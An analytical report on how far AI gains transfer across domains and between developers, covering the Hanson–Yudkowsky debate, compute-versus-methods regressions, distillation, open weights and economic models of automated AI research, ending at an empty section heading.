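Dwarkesh Patel previously took developers' purchases of training environments as a sign of weak transfer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, based largely on its progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from school competitions. By the autumn of 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize.

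The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proof, with very little evidence that it could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to, whereas AI developers can use a recipe that trains a better model without knowing why it works. Working through a long list of possible training improvements could therefore be enormously valuable to a developer, even though doing the same with minor conjectures would do little for mathematics.

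Patel's main example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that attention, one of its main components, could help a network carry information across long sequences. Patel and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas think someone could have combined the components two years earlier. On this view, AI research needs persistence and the ability to connect existing ideas, which are the strengths that models have shown in mathematics.

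The example benefits from hindsight, because in 2015 the transformer would have been one of a great many promising combinations, and somebody would have had to test them. Testing costs much more in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but a developer has to train a model, perhaps a large one, to find out whether a new training method works. Testing 1,000 ideas at $100,000 each would cost $100 million, however quickly an AI could think of them.

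Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about rapid progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion on 27 November between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about the *software-only singularity*, in which a developer has a fixed amount of compute and roughly fixed real-world data. Better AI uses these more efficiently to produce still better AI, and the cycle continues until perhaps ten years of progress have happened in six months.

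Erdil thought the evidence too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He narrowly expected developers to fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected models' remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear soon afterwards. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

Patel and Erdil need not disagree about transfer in general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still holds that models lack basic learning abilities that people use at work, and calls it "totally wrong" to infer from a system like GPT-6 that AI can automate all white-collar jobs. Patel's forecast can hold even if transfer is narrow, because Patel considers AI research unusually close to what models already do well and expects automated researchers to then supply the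 missing abilities. Erdil co-wrote the 2025 essay predicting that more varied training would widen transfer.

Patel and Erdil disagree about a narrower premise, that skill at well-defined, checkable problems carries over to whatever limits AI research when compute is fixed. Writing code faster does not help much if the chips are already busy. A developer in that position needs to learn more from each experiment by choosing better ones and interpreting them well. Patel's argument holds only if mathematical and coding ability produces that skill, or if so many experiments that use little compute are informative that choosing well hardly matters. If neither is true, Erdil's scepticism is justified even if AI takes over nearly all of the programming.

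Current evidence slightly favors Patel's view on the skills themselves. Claude has become better at choosing next steps, and Codex contributed to the ideas behind a leading model. But OpenAI's agents still do little high-level planning, and the company's researchers complain about the agents' judgment. OpenAI's November survey also weakly suggests that compute is the tighter constraint. To keep the best coding agents, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff but only 30% of its compute. The question was hypothetical, though, and people may judge such trades badly.

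METR's figure of 1.9 cannot settle the matter because it does not isolate what AI would achieve with a fixed supply of chips. OpenAI likewise notes that its researchers now run more experiments partly because the company has more compute. *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to predict the course of automated research. A developer could test the premise by giving two similar teams equal compute and the same goal, such as reducing the cost of training a model to a given level, and allowing only one to use agents. If the team with agents found much larger savings, the skills that models learned from code and mathematics would be transferring to the part of research where Erdil doubts they will.

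## How far gains pass from one developer to another

If AI makes one developer's research much faster, the size of that developer's lead will depend on how soon rivals can use its discoveries. Even if gains transfer widely between domains, rivals benefit only when those gains spill over to them. People disagreed about how much spillover to expect long before the first large language model.

### The 2008 debate

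Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how far gains pass between developers in late 2008, in blog posts collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that each help improve the others. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

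The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

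Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because its output feeds back into its own design much faster. He also expected improvements to stay where they were made, because researchers in 2008 were building AI on many incompatible designs, with no common format for passing what one system had learned to another. The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives his example of two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Even if they have the same design, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so neither can read the other's thoughts. Changes to source code would face a similar barrier, so an AI could improve its own code more easily than it could sell the improvement to an AI with different code.

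Hanson saw the variety of designs as a sign that the field was young. New technologies often start in many forms (some early cars ran on steam) and converge once people learn what works. Hanson expected AI designs to converge too, which would make sharing easier. He also thought that an AI's abilities would come mainly from the amount of knowledge and computing power it had, and little from new architectures. For that reason he admired Cyc, a project to enter a vast number of facts about the world by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents.

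### What makes a lead larger

During the debate, Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The table applies some of them to AI developers.

| Factor | Effect on the lead | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Increases it | Some developers have far more chips than others |
| Cumulative advantage | Increases it | A better model helps to build the next one |
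| Lumpy design | Increases it | Quality depends on a few crucial choices |
| Long effort before a result counts | Increases it | A developer works for months before releasing a model |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Increases it | Contracts forbid staff to reveal methods |
| Information leaks | Reduces it | Researchers publish papers or change employers |
| Shared standards | Reduces it | Most developers use similar network designs |
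| Dependence on one another | Reduces it | Google supplies chips to Anthropic |

Leaks and shared standards reinforce each other, because a leaked method is more useful to a rival whose models have the same basic design. Hanson thought this was largely why the transitions to farming and industry left competitors less unequal than some earlier transitions had. Yudkowsky accepted that these factors mattered, but thought the most important were cumulative advantage and *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

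As the number of developers grows, the best one tends to have a smaller lead over the second best but a larger lead over the mean. If the quality of each developer's model is a random draw from the same bell curve, the better of two developers has an expected lead of 1.13 standard deviations over the other and 0.56 over the mean. With ten developers, the best has an expected lead of only 0.54 over the second best, but 1.54 over the mean.

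### Large and small discoveries

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how *lumpy* AI progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large discoveries instead of many small ones. Suppose two developers each make an average of *n* discoveries a year at random times, each worth *s* units of progress, and each can copy the other's discoveries after a delay of *d* years. Once this has gone on for a while, the typical gap between them (its standard deviation) is

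gap = *s* × √(2*nd*)

Both developers make an average of 100 units of progress a year by their own work in every row of this table:

| Discoveries a year | Progress from each | Typical gap if copying takes a year | Typical gap if copying takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 25 | 71 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 141 | 41 |

Luck mostly evens out when discoveries are small, so neither developer gets far ahead. If discoveries are large, one developer's lead can exceed a year's average progress, and a noticeable gap remains even when the other copies quickly.

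Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, as evidence that AI progress comes in large lumps. The program taught itself Go without using anything people had learned about the game, and it quickly became stronger than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, is only weak evidence of how large such events usually are, and that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

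The Go program was a large advance, but DeepMind's lead did not last. DeepMind published the method, and in May 2018 Facebook released a free reimplementation, ELF OpenGo, that had won all 14 of its games against top professional players. Progress can therefore come in large jumps without staying with one developer if the discovery is easy to describe and rivals have enough chips to use it.

Hanson proposed a more systematic test based on citations. Papers with ten times their field's average number of citations are about equally rare in most academic fields. If machine learning had unusually large discoveries, its citations should be distributed more unequally than those in other fields. Hanson predicted that they would not be distributed more unequally.

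Hanson recognised a weakness in the test but thought it unlikely to matter. Citations may measure a paper's rank rather than the size of its contribution, because researchers may cite the best paper of the year equally often whether it doubled efficiency or raised it by 2%. Citations also miss anything that developers keep secret. And small discoveries can combine into a sudden jump, as they did in the first atomic bomb, where most of the individual advances produced no explosion until physicists and engineers combined them.

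### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since no leading model relies on its hand-entered facts. Language models hold an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they learn it from text.

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most developers now use neural networks, usually some version of the transformer, so an improvement to that design can help with text, speech and images at many companies. Learned content is also easier to combine than Yudkowsky expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the example of two image generators fine-tuned differently from the same starting point. Averaging their weights can produce a working model that combines features of both.

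The essay concludes that Hanson did somewhat better overall, but its evidence on sharing mostly concerns what is technically possible, and developers can still refuse to share. UberTool planned to keep its main improvements to itself, and Anthropic did much the same when it had METR remove evidence that might help other developers. Developers have more reason to keep their methods secret when their designs are similar, because a rival could use a leaked method almost immediately.

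The essay also sides with Hanson on compute. Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter much more than larger computers, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. But between 2012 and 2020, the compute that developers used for training doubled about every six months, and performance rose with it. This seemed to refute Yudkowsky's view, though more recent evidence is less one-sided.

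### Shared methods and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much of the difference between models comes from compute, from methods common to the whole field, and from advantages that one developer has over the rest. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their equation is

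*Yᵢ* = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀(*cᵢ*) + *δₜ* + *νⱼ* + *εᵢ*

*Yᵢ* is the score of model *i* in log-odds, ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)), where *y* is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for guessing. An adjusted score of 50% becomes 0. *β*₀ is a constant.

| Term | What it covers | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *β* log₁₀(*cᵢ*) | Training compute, *cᵢ* | Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69% |
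| *δₜ* | Anything that improved all developers' models between periods | Equivalent to 7.5 times the compute from the first period to the last |
| *νⱼ* | Anything that one developer consistently does better | Equivalent to up to 61 times the compute, compared with small developers |
| *εᵢ* | Everything else about the particular model | A 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles at the main developers |

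To express an effect as an amount of compute, one asks how much extra compute would have raised the score equally. For the last period, *δ* is 0.692 and *β* is 0.789, so the multiple is

10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5

By this measure, a developer in late 2024 needed less than a seventh of the compute needed in early 2023 to reach the same score. The main period effects are about 20 months apart, which implies a gain of roughly 3.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. The sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues is higher, though they describe it as broadly consistent with earlier work.

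Compute mattered most for the strongest models. The table compares the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
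| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, which they summarise as 80% to 90% at the frontier.

These figures depend on an outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, some 5,000 times as many as Llama 2 70B. If the true figure were ten times lower and *β* stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be most of the improvement. The main pattern also held without any of the models whose compute estimates came from the same source.

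### Where the regression misses spillover

The shared 7.5-fold gain does not directly measure spillover, because it would look the same whether developers copied one another or independently found similar methods at about the same time. It may also include improvement from test questions that leaked into training data.

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Among the 122 models from major developers, the regression implies a shared gain of only 2.2-fold, too small to distinguish from no gain. Most of the original gain may therefore have come from spillover, with small developers adopting methods that large ones already used. But among the larger half of those 122 models, the implied gain is about 51-fold. The data are not enough to determine how quickly methods spread among leading developers.

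The estimates for individual developers have a different problem, which is that the regression counts only the compute used to train the final model. Microsoft and Nvidia appear most efficient, at about 61 times the level of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and Nvidia made one of its efficient small models by cutting down and distilling a larger one. Part of Microsoft's apparent advantage therefore came from OpenAI. The estimate for OpenAI itself is about 10 times, but the range within one standard error runs from 1.4 to 79.

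### Kaplan's different conclusion

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than that in any single training run.

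The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), but a reply there notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Anthropic had already said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Kaplan and Mertens and colleagues can both be right, partly because the share of progress that comes from methods depends on how fast compute grew:

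share from methods = log(efficiency growth) ÷ [log(efficiency growth) + log(compute growth)]

If compute grows 5,000-fold while efficiency improves 7.5-fold, as in the regression, methods account for 19% of progress. If a developer's compute grows only fourfold over two years while its efficiency improves sixfold each year, methods account for 72%. A company that scales up its training runs slowly will therefore get most of its progress from methods, even if compute is as useful as ever.

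The two also cover different models. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they could not measure the compute those models use while answering. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, scores 140.5 and GPT-4.5 scores 137. Both models came out in the same month, and GPT-4.5 used at least 40 times as much training compute if the outside estimate for it is right. This is good evidence for Kaplan's view, although Anthropic tested Claude models in its own best configuration and OpenAI's models in publicly available ones.

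The regression also ends in March 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The trend alone cannot show how much of the acceleration came from better methods.

Some methods work much better at large scale, so how much of a gain is credited to methods and how much to compute depends partly on definitions. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. The larger gain requires both the method and the compute. A regression that gives every method a fixed multiplier may attribute part of that gain to compute.

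Finding better methods takes compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

With the same labour, ten times as much compute for experiments would make progress 2.8 times as fast. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a rival that learns of a method can skip most of the experiments that led to it. If Kaplan is right about the source of recent gains, leaks could close much more of the gap between developers than Mertens and colleagues' results suggest.

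### Publication and staff moves

Leading developers publish much less about their training methods than they used to. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 showed how good their models had become without revealing how to build them. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have often disclosed more.

Some of what developers publish is valuable. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists several openly described techniques. One is Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, which roughly doubled efficiency according to the comment. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a doubling is worth four to five months of progress to a developer without an equivalent technique. Another is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek. It compares several answers to the same question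 and favours those that score above the group's average, so the developer does not have to train a second network to judge them.

Researchers who change employers can take unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, who had led research there, founded Anthropic in 2021. Another founder, Jared Kaplan, had worked with OpenAI on the scaling laws that developers use to plan training runs. Those laws were public, but the founders also had experience training large language models, which few people outside OpenAI had at the time.

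Even a little information can save a lot of work. In the earlier example of testing 1,000 training ideas for $100 million, suppose ten of them work. A researcher who remembers which ten could help a new employer reproduce them for about $1 million without taking any code. A contract can forbid this, but a court would struggle to distinguish a trade secret from good judgment about what to try. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the industry's progress spreads this way.

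### Distillation and open weights

Distillation passes on a model's skills without revealing how its developer trained it. A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities trains the student to minimise

−Σ *q*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

where *q*(*x*) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the student's. An outsider who rents the teacher usually sees only the text it writes. In that case *q* is 1 for the token the teacher chose and 0 for all the others, and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. It loses some information but works between models with completely different designs, because the models communicate in ordinary text. Yudkowsky expected AIs with different designs to have no such common language.

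In January 2025, DeepSeek tested distillation on a 32-billion-parameter base model from another developer, Alibaba's Qwen. After extensive reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on a mathematics contest. A copy trained instead on solutions from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model scored 72.6%. A follower can therefore get better results by training a small model on a stronger model's solutions than by repeating the stronger model's training method on the small one.

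Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, a student model trained to imitate a larger one learned mathematics well, but its scores on tasks that needed little reasoning fell by more than half. Copying answers in one domain may do little for others, so a developer would have to collect answers in every domain where it wanted to catch up. Developers also hide much of their models' reasoning and try to block suspicious accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is accurate, those safeguards slowed copying but did not prevent it.

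Open weights spread capability further, because anyone with suitable computers can run the model, fine-tune it or use it as a teacher. They do not reveal the training data or the failed experiments. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. A year earlier, it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. The later estimate is now over a year old, and faster progress since then may have lengthened or shortened the lag.

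A comparison with released models also understates how far behind rivals are. 机器之心 reproduces scores from Anthropic's version of the capability index, some of them for models that the company has not released:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unreleased | August | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | September | 181.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 176.4 |
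| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | November | 186.3 |

This report uses Anthropic's announced date of November for Fable 5.2, although 机器之心 gives September in one place. In September, Anthropic had an internal model stronger than any it had released by November. Claude's scores rose by 38.9 points in the roughly 20 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Fable 5.2, or about 23 points a year. At that rate, the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model represents three to four months of progress. An open-weight developer three months behind Fable 5.2 would be six or seven months behind the model available to Anthropic's researchers, and could not distil that model because outsiders have no access to it.

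By the same conversion, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was less than two months behind Fable 5.2, and the difference in test settings could explain some or all of that gap. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November, but Anthropic had no capability score for it. These figures suggest that the two companies are close, but they do not show which has the better internal model.

### Two proofs in four hours

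On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

The result concerns the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. VP ≠ VNP means that as the table grows, the additions and multiplications needed to compute its permanent increase faster than any fixed power of its width, *n*. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum that each company proved:

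| Developer | Minimum number of operations |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) |
| OpenAI | exp(Ω((log *n*)^(5/4))) |

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant multiple of". Anthropic's bound is stronger for large tables because 4/3 is greater than 5/4. Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques were similar, in that both proofs compress the calculation and then use a classic method called diagonalization. 张 reports that some key steps differ.

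Although Anthropic published four hours before OpenAI, it is very unlikely that the companies found their proofs four hours apart. If each company had finished at a random moment in the same 60 days and published immediately, the chance of a gap of four hours or less would be about 1 in 180. More probably, OpenAI already had a proof, or was close to one, and released it in response to Anthropic's. Anthropic may also have held its proof for days or weeks while it prepared the paper and a computer-checkable version. The gap between the discoveries could therefore be much longer than four hours, and OpenAI may even have been first.

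OpenAI's model could also have used Anthropic's paper, which would make the episode an example of very fast spillover. The weaker bound and the different steps count somewhat against direct copying. But hearing that a proof existed might have been enough, since that would have justified OpenAI using far more compute on the problem. Dated records from both companies could distinguish these possibilities.

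Which company solves one problem first is a poor guide to which is ahead overall, because each company chooses which problems to attempt and how much compute to spend. A day later, OpenAI released a proof that settled how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. The exponent is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), and OpenAI had proved the other half of the result in October. Anthropic had recently proved the Riemann hypothesis. A better test would be to give both companies' internal models the same unsolved problems and the same compute, then compare how many each could solve before seeing the other's answers.

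## What transfer implies for the speed of takeoff

A lead of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly, and wide transfer is one reason it might. The argument has three premises:

1. Gains in AI reach every part of AI research that progress depends on.
2. Better AI research improves models in many domains at once.
3. Improvements do not get harder to find faster than research effort grows.

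If all three are true, each generation of models speeds up work on the next, and progress accelerates sharply in most domains. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of the argument in which robotics lags and regulation slows the use of AI in medicine and law, but automated researchers soon solve the remaining problems.

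### Two domains that improve each other

Feedback that would die out in one domain can keep itself going when two domains share it. Suppose that each unit of gain in coding leads to a further 0.5 units in coding, because a better coding model helps its developer build the next one, and to *s* units in mathematics. Gains in mathematics likewise lead to 0.5 units in mathematics and *s* in coding. The total gain in each round is then 0.5 + *s* times the total in the round before. If *s* is below 0.5, one initial unit in coding eventually produces

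1 + (0.5 + *s*) + (0.5 + *s*)² + … = 1 ÷ (0.5 − *s*)

units altogether, including the first.

| Transfer to the other domain (*s*) | Total after 10 more rounds | Total after 50 more rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 18.5 | 1,281 | No limit |

Feedback within each domain is 0.5 in every row, which is too weak to sustain growth on its own. Only *s* changes, so transfer between the domains determines whether the gains die out or grow without limit.

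Transfer has to run in both directions for the gains to grow without limit. If each unit in coding produced 0.9 units in mathematics but mathematics did nothing for coding, the first unit would lead to 2 units in coding and 3.6 in mathematics, and then progress would stop. For the gains to keep growing, each unit in mathematics would have to produce more than about 0.28 units in coding.

Weak transfer can also sustain growth if it reaches enough domains. With ten domains, each unit of gain needs to produce only 0.06 units in each of the other nine, because 0.5 + 9 × 0.06 = 1.04. But growth of 4% per round would be dramatic if a round took a day and hardly noticeable if it took a year. The example also assumes constant rates, but in practice they would probably fall as developers used up the easiest improvements.

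Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a more general model of this kind in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced a *singularity*, or unlimited growth in a finite time, within six years. Because the simulation includes some automation in other sectors, it is not evidence that automating software research alone would be enough.

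### Bottlenecks in research

In the earlier example of a ten-week project, the tasks that AI could not speed up limited the overall gain. When two tasks are equally necessary, their *harmonic mean* is often a better guide to the overall speed than an ordinary average:

harmonic mean = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

If AI makes one of two tasks 100 times as fast and leaves the other at human speed, the ordinary average of the two speeds is 50.5, but the harmonic mean is only about 2. Making the faster task a million times as fast as a person still leaves the harmonic mean at about 2. Keeping the faster task at 100 and making the slower one 10 times as fast raises it to about 18. An AI system's weakest research skill can therefore matter far more than its strongest, which makes it very important whether gains in coding and mathematics transfer to that skill.

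Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same reasoning to the production of ideas. In their main model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. The harmonic mean is one case of their formula. If AI takes over some tasks and then no more, research gets a single boost, but its long-run growth is no faster than before. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently faster but still steady, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Growth explodes only if AI takes over every task and past discoveries make new ones easier. When the tasks are better substitutes for one another, partial automation can be enough to make growth explode.

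Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much partial automation could help. Suppose that a third of research spending already goes on equipment and other non-human inputs, that the total budget is fixed, and that the tasks combine as in a harmonic mean. Even if machines become infinitely good at everything they do, the speed of research can rise by at most

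1 ÷ (⅔ × *ρ*)²

where *ρ* is the share of today's human research tasks that people still do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum increase in speed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The formula squares *ρ* because automation helps in two ways: it leaves fewer slow tasks, and the same budget pays for more people to work on each of them. A tenfold acceleration, which Jones uses as the threshold for "transformative" AI, therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks and be infinitely good at them. If AI takes over 80% of the tasks, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough.

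Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, which would correspond to a limit of just over four times. The comparison is rough because people still supervised that work.

The severity of bottlenecks is an empirical question. Jones cites an earlier study he co-wrote, which found bottlenecks in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered. In the median field, they were about as strong as the harmonic mean implies. But the study compared teams of people, and machines may combine differently. Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

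Bottlenecks may slow AI research less than they slow most fields. Jones suggests that extremely capable AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, whereas drug development also needs laboratory experiments. AI research is in between, since much of it is programming but researchers need chips to test their ideas.

Bottlenecks may also be temporary. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In the table above, the limit rises from 9 to 225 when AI takes over 90% of the human tasks instead of half. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong reason to doubt that today's agents, which do little high-level planning, will cause a very sharp acceleration. They are a weaker reason to doubt that later systems will, because models have also been getting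 better at the tasks that hold research back.

Partial automation could slow progress. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which each innovation has a step that machines can do and a step that needs people. If machines do their step almost instantly, innovations replace one another so quickly that nobody can recover the cost of the human step. Companies then stop paying for that step, and growth tapers off.

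### Domains that need their own data

Even if AI research speeds up greatly, some domains may improve slowly because they depend on things AI research cannot supply. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI system that improves its own performance on mental tasks without limit. If physical tasks are also essential, the economy may grow only modestly faster. But if the system's intelligence also speeds up innovation in physical tasks, productivity in those tasks explodes too.

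Natural laws may prevent a fast takeoff. Computers became about 10¹¹ times as fast between the 1940s and 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, partly because thermodynamics limits their efficiency. This is a better argument for a slow takeoff of impact than for a slow takeoff of capability, since an AI system could design and run a power plant as well as any engineer and still be unable to exceed the physical limit.

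Companies may also use faster research mainly to extend what they already do. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), automation makes it relatively easier to combine ideas from distant fields, yet firms may end up combining ideas that are closer together. This can happen because automation also lowers the cost of research and attracts more firms, which affects how soon each discovery is replaced and therefore which projects are worth pursuing. It depends on the assumption that the opportunities a discovery creates vary with the distance between the ideas it combines. Without that assumption, automation would always lead to more distant combinations.

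A more direct objection is that each domain needs its own data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which performing a task generates data about it, and that data makes AI better at the task. AI takes over when it becomes cheaper than a worker. Its productivity at a task is

productivity = *f* × (effective data)^*η*

where *f* measures how well the task suits AI and *η*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly extra data loses value. If *η* is 0.2, twice as much data makes AI 15% more productive. *Effective data* includes data from other tasks, weighted by how useful it is, so the weights represent transfer.

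Without any transfer, automation can stall. If customers can easily replace one task's output with another's, investment goes to the tasks AI already does well. These generate still more data, while people keep doing the rest indefinitely. Farboodi and colleagues show that transfer prevents this as long as every task can benefit from every other task's data, either directly or through a chain of other tasks. For example, data from warehouse robots might help with hospital deliveries, and data from those deliveries might help with patient care. AI eventually takes over almost all tasks, however easily they substitute for one another and however unequally they benefit from data.

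"Eventually" can be a very long time. Farboodi and colleagues calculate the pace for a case with no transfer, a fixed amount of capital (such as chips and robots), and tasks that are not close substitutes. In the long run, the share of tasks that people still do is proportional to

*t*^(−*η* ÷ (1 − *η*))

where *t* is time. If *η* is 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, and halving the human share takes 16 times as long as has already passed. If people still did 4% of tasks after ten years, they would do 2% after 160 years. Most of the change can happen much sooner, though. In one of the numerical examples, progress slowed noticeably only after AI had taken over about 95% of tasks.

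Farboodi and colleagues then add transfer in simulations, still with a fixed amount of capital. When tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a shortage of another, spreading the same amount of transfer over more tasks barely changes the pace. The economy already has to produce more of the tasks that are short of data, so their data catches up anyway. Stronger transfer gives automation a one-time boost but doesn't change its long-run speed. Wider transfer helps much more when tasks are close substitutes, because it keeps investment from concentrating on a few of them.

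This is compatible with the earlier calculation for ten domains because each extra domain there increased the total transfer, whereas these simulations kept the total constant and spread it more widely.

Strong transfer within one group of tasks can delay the automation of others. Suppose that progress on one software task makes AI much better at other software tasks but does little for the rest of the economy. As AI gets better at software, using chips for anything else means giving up increasingly valuable software work. The rest of the economy may then be automated later than it would have been with weaker transfer among software tasks.

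If people can invest the extra output in more capital, growth can accelerate. More data makes chips and robots more productive, and the added output pays for more of them, which then generate more data. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can then become unlimited in a finite time, even if extra data loses value quickly. Their proof assumes identical tasks and no transfer. In their model, then, transfer can determine whether automation reaches every task, but investment has more influence on how fast it does so.

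AI research hardly features in this model, which treats better algorithms mainly as a reduction in the cost of capital. But if automated researchers soon find ways for models to learn from much less data, as Kokotajlo expects, the objection about data would weaken, because a shortage would delay progress in a domain much less. Nobody has shown that they will, but people's ability to learn a new job quickly suggests that it is possible.

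### How quickly returns diminish

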